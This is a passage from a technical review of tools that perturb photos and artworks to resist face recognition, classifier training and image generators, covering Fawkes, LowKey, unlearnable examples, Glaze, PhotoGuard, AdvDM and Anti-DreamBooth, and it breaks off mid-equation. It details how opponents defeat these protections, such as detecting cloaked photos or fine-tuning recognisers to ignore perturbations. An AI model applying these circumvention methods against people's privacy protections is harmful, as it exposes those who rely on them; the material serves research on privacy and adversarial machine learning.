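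People keep posting photos and opponents keep collecting them, so Radiya-Dixit and colleagues define a dynamic game played in rounds. In round $i$, the protector releases new altered photos $\tilde{X}_i$, and the opponent may train on everything collected so far. Both may change their methods between rounds, but the protector cannot change photos that the opponent already has.

The opponent can also ignore new photos. Suppose that in round $i$ the opponent finds a training method that resists all the perturbations the protector used up to round $j$. Training on the photos from those rounds alone is then enough, because a face changes slowly. The paper cites earlier research in which models trained on pictures of people aged 20 reliably recognised them at 30. Better cloaks in later rounds do not help. For the photos from the first $j$ rounds to protect someone, they would have to satisfy

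$$\mathrm{train}_i\left(\tilde{X}_1, \ldots, \tilde{X}_j\right)(x) \neq y \quad \text{for every } i \ge j$$

for as long as the face stays recognisable. The protector needs every future method to fail, whereas the opponent needs only one to work.

This contradicts what the makers of Fawkes expected. Ben Zhao, who led the work, told the University of Chicago's computer science department that there might be "short term countermeasures" but that such tools would keep a significant role in the long run. In 2021, the department described a "cat-and-mouse arms race" between Fawkes and Microsoft's Azure. Updates to Fawkes can still help protect photos that nobody has posted yet, but Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that they come too late for photos already posted.

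They tested two kinds of opponent, one who studies the protection and one who knows nothing about it. Both tests used more than 50,000 FaceScrub photos of 530 people. In each run, one person altered the 70% of their photos that the opponent would collect, and the other 529 people altered none. The opponent computed embeddings with a fixed model and gave each unaltered test photo the name of the person in the collected photo with the nearest embedding. The team repeated this with 20 different protected people and averaged the error rates.

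### An opponent who studies the tool

Anyone can run Fawkes or LowKey, including the developers of face recognition systems. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, told Hill that Fawkes had not interfered with his system and that cloaked photos could help the company interpret altered images.

To show how this could work, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the protection tools on the public photos of half the people in FaceScrub, which didn't require knowing how the tools worked inside. They then fine-tuned a recognition model called WebFace to give the altered and unaltered photos of each person the same name. They hoped the model would learn to ignore the perturbations on other people's photos as well.

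Before the fine-tuning, WebFace misidentified protected people in 55% to 77% of test photos, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for unprotected people. Afterwards, its error rate for protected people was no higher than for the average person. The result also held on PubFig, a collection of celebrity photos not used in the fine-tuning.

The operator of a face recognition system has an easier task than someone defending a classifier against adversarial examples in general. The operator only has to withstand perturbations that protectors computed earlier against other models, rather than new ones computed against the improved model.

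The same access also lets an opponent find out who uses protection. The team trained a detector on altered and unaltered photos of 25 people and tested it on photos of 20 others. For both LowKey and Fawkes at its strongest setting, the detector found 99.8% of the altered photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were altered. An opponent could use it to discard altered photos and rely on any unaltered ones. A detector trained only on Fawkes photos also worked well on LowKey photos, but one trained on LowKey photos found just 43.9% of the Fawkes photos. A new tool may therefore escape detection until the opponent gets a copy.

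A protection tool could add a different secret random element to each user's perturbations, so that a model trained on some people's perturbations would not resist anyone else's. In a footnote, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call designing such a tool an open problem. FaceCloak, the system in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026), makes a separate mask for each person from one photo. These masks may still be predictable, because an opponent with the same software could make masks for thousands of other faces and train on those. Even a secret element would not help against an opponent who waits for better models.

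### An opponent who waits

This opponent keeps the photos and tries each new recognition model on them, without knowing that any have been altered. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested seven models. The original Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only on WebFace, its surrogate. Fawkes 1.0, released in April 2021 with a newer surrogate, caused errors on every test photo with that surrogate and also worked on several older models. It failed on MagFace, a model from March 2021, and on a version of OpenAI's CLIP that the team had adapted to faces. LowKey worked on every model except CLIP.

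These tests show that the tools transfer badly to new kinds of models, which is slightly different from showing that perturbations lose their effect over time. MagFace came out a month before Fawkes 1.0, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The original Fawkes did predate MagFace, but it had already failed on older models.

CLIP also needed adapting. Without adaptation, it was wrong on 17% of unaltered photos, and LowKey raised that only to 29%. Fine-tuning it on faces cut its error rate on unaltered photos to below 5% but removed most of its resistance to LowKey. The team then averaged the weights of the original and fine-tuned versions in a proportion that kept both accuracy and resistance high. This version was wrong on 8% of unprotected test photos and 16% of LowKey-protected ones, so LowKey had lost most of its effect. An opponent who didn't know about LowKey would have needed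 some other reason to mix the weights this way.

A separate experiment on ordinary photographs better tests whether protection lasts as classifiers improve. The team altered pictures to mislead four classifiers that were available in 2015, with a budget of 16/255. These classifiers had the right label among their five best guesses for 93% of the original pictures and none of the altered ones. On the same altered pictures, a network from December 2015 scored 36% and a vision transformer from October 2020 scored 86%, compared with the transformer's 97% on the originals. Progress was uneven, as one network from 2018 scored 79% but two from 2019 scored only 61%. Newer models therefore vary widely in how well they overcome the protection, but an opponent can try them all and keep the best.

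Switching to a better tool does not make up for photos already shared with a weaker cloak. The surrogate for Fawkes 1.0 had an error rate of 100% when all of a person's photos carried the new cloak, but only 6% when half of them carried the original cloak instead. The original version had already been downloaded 500,000 times, and its users could not replace the photos that opponents had copied.

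This result follows from the matching rule, under which a new photo needs only one good match. A single unaltered photo among a person's altered ones was also enough to defeat all the tools tested. That photo might come from a friend, an employer or a newspaper. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that an opponent could use only photos from before the first tools appeared, so even a perfect cloak would come too late for most people. This argument is weaker for someone who was a child then or had no public photos, but the others still apply.

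### Where the argument stops

The argument depends on which side can adapt last. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues explicitly exempt evasion, because the opponent then has to choose a model first and the protector can adapt to it. Patterns painted on the face are a form of evasion. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), they worked well against convolutional networks but had mixed results against vision transformers. The protector may lose the advantage once a camera has saved the picture, because the opponent can run a later model on it and the paint in the picture can no longer be changed.

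The experiments by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also have limits. They used tidy, correctly labelled collections of celebrity photos and protected one person at a time, which probably made recognition easier for the opponent. Two other choices favoured the protector. The team counted only the closest match, although a list of 50 candidates is often good enough for the police. The photos were also already cropped and aligned, so the perturbations did not have to survive an unknown system's processing.

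How far the argument applies also depends on what counts as success. An opponent with enough time and a few unaltered photos will probably defeat a cloak. But testing is needed to establish how long a particular cloak lasts against opponents who make no special effort, and recent results conflict.

### What newer tests add

Most face cloaks since LowKey have had the narrower aim of stopping the altered photo itself from matching the person. Published success rates often exceed 90%, but Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, found that many of these figures come from unrealistic tests. Real systems find the face, align it and crop it before computing an embedding. The team examined 13 methods published between 2021 and 2026, and found no alignment step in any of the post-2021 testing procedures they could read. Most of those procedures shrank the whole photo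 to the size the model expects, and others cropped a box around the face.

They passed the same altered photos to recognisers in both ways. The table shows the percentage of altered photos that no longer matched the person's unaltered one. The first two columns of figures are for four recognisers from 2016 to 2019, with the perturbation always computed on three and tested on the fourth. The other two columns are for three newer recognisers that were not used to compute the perturbations.

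| Perturbation | Older models, whole photo | Older models, aligned face | Newer models, whole photo | Newer models, aligned face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient method | 54.8 | 24.4 | 40.9 | 1.9 |
| The same, computed through the alignment | 68.2 | 74.6 | 56.8 | 47.3 |
| Method that concentrates its budget | 92.9 | 86.0 | 75.5 | 35.1 |
| The same, computed through the alignment | 95.9 | 98.2 | 93.0 | 83.9 |

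The plain method gives almost no protection against newer models when the face is aligned. Its perturbation depends on exactly which points of the photo a system samples when shrinking it. Moving those points by half a pixel of the shrunken image cut the method's success on one model by 55.5 percentage points. The problem also appeared on commercial services. On Face++, the plain method gave 13% protection, although the unrealistic test had predicted 72%.

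The rows computed through the alignment are more encouraging for protectors. LowKey had used the same technique in 2021, which may help explain its results on Amazon. The last figure in the table shows that perturbations computed on models from 2016 to 2019 still worked on newer ones 84% of the time, so waiting for a newer model does not automatically defeat an old perturbation. However, none of these recognisers had trained on altered photos, so the result does not cover an opponent who studies the tool.

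*AuraMask* (2026) tested two older tools, LowKey and Fawkes, by comparing altered photos with their originals on three recognition models. The models still matched 47% to 97% of the pairs after LowKey, and 64% to almost 100% after Fawkes. The paper proposes visible filters that are meant to look attractive. One group of these filters beat the older tools on the model used to train it but did poorly on models not used in training. Another group also worked on a model not used in its training.

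A cloaked photo may also contain information that identifies the person even when a recogniser fails to match it. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) used an image generator to rebuild faces from the embeddings of photos cloaked with Fawkes at its middle setting. A different recogniser often accepted the rebuilt faces as the right people, so the cloak had moved the embeddings without removing the identifying information.

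Some recent protections hold up well against image processing. *AEGIS* (2025) alters three-dimensional face avatars rather than photos. After 49 kinds of processing, including compression, noise removal and face restoration, a recogniser verified only 0.44% of the avatars on average. For a less visible version, the average was 4.83%, and the figure reached 15% after the heaviest cleaning. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) also reports that its protection stays fairly high against "adaptive" opponents, but those opponents only smooth the picture with standard filters. Fawkes had also survived blur and compression in its makers' tests, but it failed a much harder test than any fixed list of filters, in which the opponent ran the tool on other people's faces and trained on the results.

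## Can data be made useless for training?

Fawkes and LowKey are designed to mislead a recogniser about one person. Unlearnable examples, which have a broader aim, are training data altered so that a model trained on them performs badly on ordinary data. In early tests, they cut the accuracy of image classifiers from about 95% to between 6% and 20%. Those tests assumed that the opponent trained a new model in the usual way and only on altered images. If any part of that assumption fails, most kinds of noise lose much of their effect.

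### Two opposite recipes

If every image already gives a loss near zero, training has almost nothing left to correct. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, therefore looked for noise that lowers the loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \min_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\right)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a surrogate model with weights $\theta$, and $\delta$ is the noise added to image $x$ with label $y$. The inner loop adjusts the noise to make the label easier for the surrogate to predict. It uses PGD with the sign reversed, so each step lowers the loss instead of raising it. The outer loop trains the surrogate on the altered images. The algorithm alternates between a few training steps and a round of noise updates until the surrogate makes almost no errors.

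The surrogate has to start untrained and learn slowly, probably because a well-trained one would predict the labels correctly from the content, leaving little loss for the noise to reduce. In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021) tried lowering the loss of a classifier that had already finished training. The resulting noise reduced a new model's accuracy only to 61%.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, took the opposite approach and raised the loss. They began with what the protector ultimately wants:

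$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\ L\left(f_{\theta(\delta)}(x),\, y\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\delta) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i L\left(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\right)$$

The inner problem, on the right, is the opponent's training run, which finds the weights that best fit the altered images. The outer problem chooses the noise that makes those weights do as badly as possible on ordinary images, drawn from $D$. Solving this exactly would mean backpropagating through a whole training run for every small change to the noise. Fowl and colleagues replaced it with a single loop:

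$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_i L\left(f_{\theta^*}(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\right)$$

The weights $\theta^*$ belong to a surrogate trained on clean images and stay fixed. This is the standard way to make an adversarial example for evasion, applied to images that someone else will train on. In a targeted variant, the protector steers all images of one class towards the same wrong class, such as every dog towards "cat".

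Both teams tested their noise on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. Huang and colleagues' noise reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on unaltered test images from 94.77% to 19.93% when computed separately for each image, and from 94.95% to 16.42% when computed once for each class. Fowl and colleagues computed error-maximising noise for each image and reduced accuracy from 94.56% to 6.25%, which is worse than guessing. Random noise on each image left accuracy at 90.52%.

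Huang and colleagues had reported that error-maximising noise does not work when computed for each image. They used 20 gradient steps, while Fowl and colleagues used 250, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Class-wise noise takes less computation to make, and the protector can add the same pattern to new images. The protector can even compute the pattern from other data. When Huang and colleagues computed it on similar classes from ImageNet, a much larger collection, it still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 10%. But an opponent can expose a shared pattern just by averaging the images of a class.

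### Why the noise works

Error-minimising and error-maximising noise are made in opposite ways, but they are similar. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used a linear classifier to predict each image's class from the noise alone. It was 100% accurate for error-minimising noise and 91.5% to 100% accurate for error-maximising noise, compared with 49.9% for clean images. The noise is therefore a shortcut, an easy clue to the label, but the images the model is used on later don't contain it.

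A small example shows how a faint clue can displace a strong one. Suppose two numbers describe each picture of a dog or a cat. The first, $c$, summarises the visible content. It averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign correctly identifies the animal in 84% of pictures. The second, $s$, measures a faint pattern unrelated to the animal and averages 0 for both, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The protector adds 0.2 to $s$ in every dog picture and subtracts 0.2 from it in every cat picture.

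If both numbers vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the most accurate classifier weights each by its average for dogs divided by its variance. That gives $1/1^2 = 1$ for the content and $0.2/0.04^2 = 125$ for the pattern:

$$\text{score} = c + 125\,s$$

An altered dog picture scores $1 + 125 \times 0.2 = 26$ on average. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{1^2 + 5^2} \approx 5.1$, so the classifier is almost never wrong about altered pictures. An ordinary dog picture lacks the added 0.2 and scores only 1 on average, with the same standard deviation, so the classifier is right 58% of the time. The training pictures did contain the content, but the pattern's natural variation outweighs it in the score.

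To check that shortcuts alone are enough, Yu and colleagues made noise without using a model or any images. They drew random points in a separate cluster for each class and turned each point into a faint mosaic of square patches. Making the noise for CIFAR-10 took less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise. Training on data with this noise reduced accuracy to 13.54%.

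The shortcut does not have to be linear. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, examined autoregressive noise, in which a fixed rule determines each value from its neighbours. A linear classifier fitted this noise worse than it fitted clean images, but the noise still reduced a network's accuracy to 13.77%. A small convolutional network can use the noise to tell the classes apart, so the shortcut is still simple for the kind of model the opponent trains.

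Error-maximising noise can also push accuracy below guessing. A dog picture steered towards "cat" contains features that networks use to recognise cats, but it keeps the label "dog", so a model trained on such pictures labels ordinary cats as dogs. When Fowl and colleagues replaced the true labels with the wrong ones that their surrogate gave the altered images, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. An opponent could not normally relabel the images this way without the protector's surrogate.

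### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces each training image with the worst version of it within a chosen budget, and recomputes that version as the model changes. Researchers developed it to make models resist evasion, but Tao and colleagues proved that it also counters unlearnable examples. Every original image lies within the protector's budget of its released version. A model that is right about everything within that distance of the released images must therefore be right about the originals too:

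$$R_{\text{nat}}(f, D) \le R_{\text{adv}}(f, \hat{D})$$

The left side is the average loss of model $f$ on the original data $D$. The right side is its average loss on the worst images within the budget around the altered data $\hat{D}$. The bound holds for any data and any model, as long as the opponent's budget is at least as large as the protector's. It is useful only if training can make the right side small.

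In the dog and cat example, suppose the opponent trains against changes of up to 0.2 in each number. Such a change can cancel the added pattern completely, but the content of a dog picture still averages at least 0.8. The best classifier now ignores the pattern and again classifies about 84% of ordinary pictures correctly.

Tao and colleagues tested six kinds of protective noise on CIFAR-10. Models trained on the protected images reached 9% to 61% accuracy with ordinary training and 83% to 87% with adversarial training. On clean data, adversarial training reached 85%, compared with 95% for ordinary training. An opponent who uses adversarial training therefore loses about ten percentage points of accuracy and needs a good deal more computation. The loss can be much larger on harder data. Fowl and colleagues note that adversarial training reduces a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet from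 76.13% to 47.91%, so some opponents may prefer other countermeasures.

*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) tried to close this gap by adding a third loop to find noise that keeps the loss low even after adversarial changes. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues adjusted the adversarial training and still reached 87.07% accuracy on images protected this way.

They also tested a countermeasure for class-wise noise that needs less computation. The opponent fits a linear classifier to the altered images, removes from every image the few directions that this classifier relies on, and trains on what remains. The table shows the percentage of clean CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 classifies correctly. For the last column, the team took a network trained on altered images and retrained only its final layer, using 5,000 clean images.

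| Noise in the training data | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Linear directions removed | Final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 87.2 | 90.2 | – |
| Error-minimising, per image | 24.6 | 85.6 | 65.2 | 39.6 |
| Error-minimising, per class | 14.5 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 34.1 |
| Error-maximising, per image | 8.0 | 85.3 | 14.7 | 70.0 |
| Autoregressive | 13.8 | 84.1 | 13.0 | 58.7 |
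| One strongly changed pixel per class | 15.4 | 11.8 | 87.9 | 47.7 |
| One pixel plus error-minimising | 20.1 | 12.2 | 39.4 | 39.0 |

Changing a single pixel defeats adversarial training because the change exceeds the budget the opponent trains against, so the bound no longer applies. However, removing linear directions recovers almost all of the lost accuracy. Only the combination in the last row withstood both methods.

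The last column shows accuracy after the final layer is retrained, which tests whether a network with low accuracy has learned anything useful. An untrained network reaches 36% after the same retraining. Class-wise error-minimising noise does no better, so it seems to prevent useful learning. With error-maximising noise, the network reaches 70%, probably because that noise consists of features of real classes. This is a poor way to build a classifier, since Fowl and colleagues reached 82% by training on 5,000 clean images alone. The 70% result matters more to owners who do not want a model to learn anything from their pictures.

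### Compression

An opponent may not need special training. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) tested 12 kinds of noise against two ordinary operations, converting images to greyscale and compressing them as JPEGs. These operations restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.73% on average. Greyscale works on noise that forms broad patches of faint colour, as error-minimising noise tends to do. JPEG compression removes fine detail, including the finer noise that comes from fully trained surrogates. An opponent who does not know which noise is present can train a model with each operation and keep the better one. Diffusion models, a more elaborate method, can also clean the images.

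### Protecting only part of the data

A protector rarely controls all the data an opponent trains on. Huang and colleagues added per-image noise to 80% of CIFAR-10 and left the rest clean. A model trained on the full set was 86.85% accurate, compared with 84.30% for a model trained on only the clean 20%. When 20% of the images had noise, accuracy was 94.38%, almost the same as with no noise.

The altered images thus add little to the model, but they do not spoil what it learns from unaltered ones. That may satisfy someone who only wants to keep their own pictures from being useful for training. It won't deter a company from scraping, because the company loses little by including the altered images.

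*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a stronger effect. Its method tries to raise the Bayes error, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve on the data. A model trained on a clean half of CIFAR-10 together with altered images reached 69.68% accuracy, compared with 91.16% for the clean half alone. Someone training a model would then do better to find and discard the altered images, which would suit many people who want to keep their data out of training.

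Noise has a more visible effect when it covers a whole class. In one test by Yu and colleagues, error-minimising noise on one class of CIFAR-10 reduced accuracy on that class to 2.4% and left accuracy on the others at 94.6%. In face recognition, a class can be a person. Huang and colleagues altered the training photos of 50 people out of 10,575, and the resulting model recognised those 50 in 16% of clean photos, compared with 86% for everyone else. In the same test, error-maximising noise lowered recognition of the 50 to 8%.

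However, these models choose from a fixed list of names, while many real systems compare embeddings. When Huang and colleagues used their model to judge whether two photos showed the same person, it still did well on the 50 protected people because it had learned to compare faces from everyone else's photos. Its performance fell nearly to the level of guessing only when all 10,575 people's photos carried noise, which individuals cannot arrange. Fowl and colleagues suggest that social media companies could alter every picture they publish, although copies scraped earlier would remain clean.

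### What a certificate covers

All the results so far come from tests against particular opponents. *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples* (2024) instead calculates an upper limit on how accurate an opponent's classifier can be on clean test data. The limit holds with at least a stated probability $q$, and only for classifiers whose weights lie in a specified region.

The second condition is the main weakness, because the opponent decides how to train and the protector cannot keep the resulting weights inside the region. The paper acknowledges that the region may need to grow to cover techniques such as adversarial training. A gap also remains between the certified limit and the accuracy that classifiers reach in practice. The method covers only class-wise noise, and removing linear directions is very effective against that kind of noise. The certificate guarantees a limit for a set of models,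 but it does not show that the data are useless to every opponent.

### Pretrained models

Most of these tests trained a network from scratch, whereas developers commonly fine-tune one that has already learned from other images. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that starting from a pretrained network is enough to make much of the older noise ineffective. Such a network has features for recognising objects, so it can connect an image's content to its label without relying on the shortcut. When they replaced the pretrained layers with random ones, a few at a time, the noise steadily regained its effect. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) also studies this weakness, with different layers frozen during fine-tuning.

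Li and colleagues propose a new method, BAIT, which tries to make noise override content. Its inner loop trains a pretrained surrogate on images that carry their own class's noise, with the correct labels. Its outer loop puts the noise for another class $j$ on an image of class $i$, and adjusts that noise until the surrogate answers $j$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\, L\left(f_{\theta}(x^i + \delta^j),\, y^j\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\, L\left(f_{\theta}(x^i + \delta^i),\, y^i\right)$$

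Even a network that can recognise dogs should therefore classify a picture of a dog with the "ship" noise as a ship. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent. The last three columns are for a network pretrained on ImageNet.

| Noise | From scratch | Pretrained | Pretrained, moderate JPEG | Pretrained, strongest JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.1 | 80.0 | 74.0 |
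| Error-minimising | 16.4 | 61.8 | 69.9 | 74.5 |
| *Robust Unlearnable Examples* | 15.2 | 74.5 | 78.3 | 75.3 |
| Synthetic noise of Yu and colleagues | 13.5 | 54.2 | 63.5 | 71.0 |
| BAIT | 10.2 | 14.4 | 17.1 | 68.1 |

Untrained surrogates do not fully explain why the older methods failed, since error-minimising noise still left accuracy at 59.8% with a pretrained surrogate. BAIT is clearly better, and an opponent can get round it only by compressing the images until they look bad. An opponent who does this loses only about six percentage points of accuracy compared with training on clean images compressed the same way.

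BAIT's noise is class-wise. The main experiments do not test it against adversarial training or the removal of linear directions, the two countermeasures most likely to defeat it. The networks were also small by current standards, and Li and colleagues found that transformers resisted the noise more than convolutional networks did. BAIT cannot protect pictures already released with older noise, just as an updated Fawkes could not protect photos already online.

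## How do Glaze, Nightshade and similar tools interfere with image generators?

Unlearnable examples are designed for classifiers, so protecting pictures from image generators requires different tools. Some target the encoder that produces a picture's latent, some target the denoiser, and others combine both. *DCT-Shield* (2025), which presents a later tool against image editing, groups earlier protections the same way.

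The tools also differ in which use of pictures they try to stop, such as fine-tuning a generator on a few pictures by one artist or of one person, editing a single picture, or training a general-purpose generator on millions of pictures from the web. The table lists six tools from 2023 and the generators their makers tested them on.

| Tool | Target | Use it tries to stop | Generators in the first tests |
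|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | Encoder | Fine-tuning on an artist's work | Stable Diffusion 2.1, DALL·E-mega |
| PhotoGuard | Encoder, or the whole generator | Editing | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
| AdvDM | Denoiser | Learning a subject or style from a few pictures, editing | An early latent diffusion model, Stable Diffusion |
| Anti-DreamBooth | Denoiser | Fine-tuning on a person's photos | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.1 |
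| Mist | Both | Fine-tuning, editing | Stable Diffusion 1.4, a NovelAI model |
| Nightshade | Encoder | Large-scale training | A small latent diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 2 and XL, DeepFloyd |

The success rates below are the makers' own claims from 2023, and most predate other researchers' methods for removing the perturbations.

### Glaze

*Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 20 pictures and less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card are enough to fine-tune a generator to imitate an artist. The team, which included the makers of Fawkes, first adapted older cloaks to this problem. Fawkes did best, but artists rated its protection successful only 41% of the time. A face recogniser's embedding mainly describes who a person is, whereas a generator's encoder must keep what the decoder needs to rebuild the whole picture, including objects, positions and colours.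 Shifting all of that takes a larger perturbation, and most of the change is wasted if the artist only wants to hide a style.

Glaze therefore aims for a copy of the same picture in another style:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert E(x+\delta) - E(\Omega(x,T)) \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\, x) < p$$

Here $x$ is the artist's picture, $\delta$ the perturbation and $E$ the encoder. $\Omega(x,T)$ is a copy of $x$ that a style-transfer model has repainted in style $T$, and $p$ is the budget, measured as perceptual distance. Both pictures show the same things in the same places, so their latents differ mainly in style, and the perturbation can concentrate on that difference. In practice, Glaze minimises a single expression with a penalty for exceeding the budget, as Fawkes did:

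$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert E(\Omega(x,T)) - E(x+\delta) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \max\left(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x+\delta,\, x) - p,\ 0\right)$$

Suppose an artist wants to protect a realistic charcoal portrait. To choose a target style, Glaze compares the average embedding of the artist's pictures with the averages for 1,119 candidate styles from WikiArt, a collection of paintings. It randomly picks a style between the 50th and 75th percentiles of distance, say Van Gogh's. Stable Diffusion then repaints the portrait in that style, keeping the sitter and pose. Over 500 steps, Glaze adjusts the pixels of the original so that its latent moves towards that of the repainted copy. This takes about a minute on a graphics card, or seven on an ordinary processor. The artist posts the adjusted original, which still looks like a charcoal drawing.

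An opponent downloads the portrait and the artist's other altered pictures, adds captions that include the artist's name, and fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on them. The encoder turns each picture into a latent that partly resembles the latent of a Van Gogh painting, so the denoiser learns to associate the artist's name with Van Gogh's style. If the opponent later asks for a picture of a castle by this artist, the image should look more like a Van Gogh.

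A generator's output varies continuously, so the image's latent does not have to reach its target. Shan and colleagues argue that even a partial shift mixes two styles badly enough to spoil the imitation. A face recogniser, by contrast, returns one name or another, so a small shift may leave its answer unchanged.

"Glaze: Protecting Artists from Style Mimicry by Text-to-Image Models" reports tests on 4 working artists, who supplied 26 to 34 unpublished pictures each, and on 195 historical artists. For each artist, a generator was fine-tuned on 80% of the pictures and prompted with captions of the rest. For 13 of these artists, people from the art community compared four imitations with four originals and rated the protection on a five-point scale. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share who rated it "successful" or "very successful" rose from 4.6% without Glaze to 94.3% with it for the working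 artists, and from 4.2% to 93.3% for the historical ones. Raters could call the protection successful either because an imitation had the wrong style or because it looked bad.

Glaze also did well in harder tests. Its success rate stayed above 90% when the artist and the opponent used different encoders, and was about 92% against a commercial imitation service, scenario.gg. When only a quarter of the opponent's pictures carried the perturbation, it was 87.2%. A generator learns from all the pictures together, so the altered ones can still affect what it produces, whereas a single unaltered photo could defeat a face cloak.

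Of 1,156 artists surveyed, more than 92% were willing to post pictures altered with a perturbation budget of 0.05. About a third were willing at 0.2, where the changes are plainly visible. Raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.2 increased the success rate only from 93.3% to 96.1%.

### PhotoGuard

Editing a picture requires no training. The opponent gives a finished generator the picture, marks the part to change and describes the change in words. Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, proposed two ways to spoil the result, which became known as PhotoGuard. The simpler version moves the picture's latent towards that of a plain grey image:

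$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert E(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}} \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The generator then loses most of its information about the picture but still follows the text. In one example, the opponent wants to turn a photo of two men watching tennis into a wedding photo. With the encoder version, the edited picture still shows two men in wedding suits, but it has visible flaws.

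The second version targets the whole editing process, $f$, so that the final output itself resembles the grey image:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{target}} \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

With this version, the wedding suits disappear too. The protector has to backpropagate through every use of the denoiser. Doing this for the full process needed more than the 40 gigabytes of memory on the team's largest graphics card, so the team used only a few denoising steps.

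They compared 60 edits of protected pictures with the same edits of the originals, limiting the perturbation to 16/255. One measure was FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is zero if they match. The FID was 130.6 for the encoder version and 167.6 for the full version. Random noise of the same strength scored 82.6 but left the edits looking almost the same, so a high FID alone does not show that an edit has failed. These measures show how much the protection changes an edit, but a changed edit could still be convincing enough to do harm.

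Salman and colleagues acknowledged that cropping, rotating or filtering a picture could undo the protection, and that it might not work on future generators. To address the second problem, they proposed a policy under which the companies that develop generators would offer the protection themselves and train each new model to respond to perturbations already in circulation. Protectors would then no longer be at a disadvantage for having to act first, because the developer, who acts later, would be helping them. The plan depends on developers agreeing or governments compelling them, and someone with an open model could probably train it to stop responding to the perturbations.

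### AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth

To train a denoiser, a developer adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a picture's latent and penalises the denoiser for predicting that noise wrongly:

$$L(x,\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\, t)\rVert_2^2\right], \qquad z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\; E(x) + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon$$

The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$ has weights $\theta$. As the step $t$ rises, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so $z_t$ goes from an almost clean latent to almost pure noise.

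AdvDM, which Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, keeps the weights fixed and looks for the perturbation that makes this error as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\ L(x+\delta,\, \theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The protector can't compute the average over every $t$ and $\epsilon$. AdvDM instead draws one random combination at each step, computes the gradient for it and moves every pixel value by 1/255 in the direction that raises the error. In the main tests, it took 40 steps and kept each pixel value within 8/255 of the original.

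AdvDM is designed to make the picture improbable according to the generator, so that the generator cannot extract its features. But the loss it raises is only an upper limit on the negative logarithm of that probability, so raising the loss does not guarantee that the picture becomes less probable. The evidence for AdvDM therefore comes mainly from experiments.

Most of these tests used textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for the subject of a few pictures without changing the generator's weights. In one test with 100 photos of aeroplanes, Liang and colleagues measured precision, the share of generated images that resemble the training images closely enough to fall within their range. Precision was 65.9% without protection, 29.5% with a perturbation budget of 2/255, 9% with 4/255 and 3.7% with 8/255. The tool was meant for paintings, but the measurements came from photos of aeroplanes,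 cats and sheep. For paintings, the team showed example images from ten artists.

DreamBooth is harder to disrupt because it fine-tunes the generator itself, usually on a handful of photos, and ties their subject to a rare word. The denoiser then changes as it learns from the altered photos. Van Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, state the protector's problem in two levels, much like the one Fowl and colleagues had posed for classifiers:

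$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_i L(x_i,\, \theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i L_{\text{DB}}(x_i+\delta_i,\, \theta), \quad \lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \eta$$

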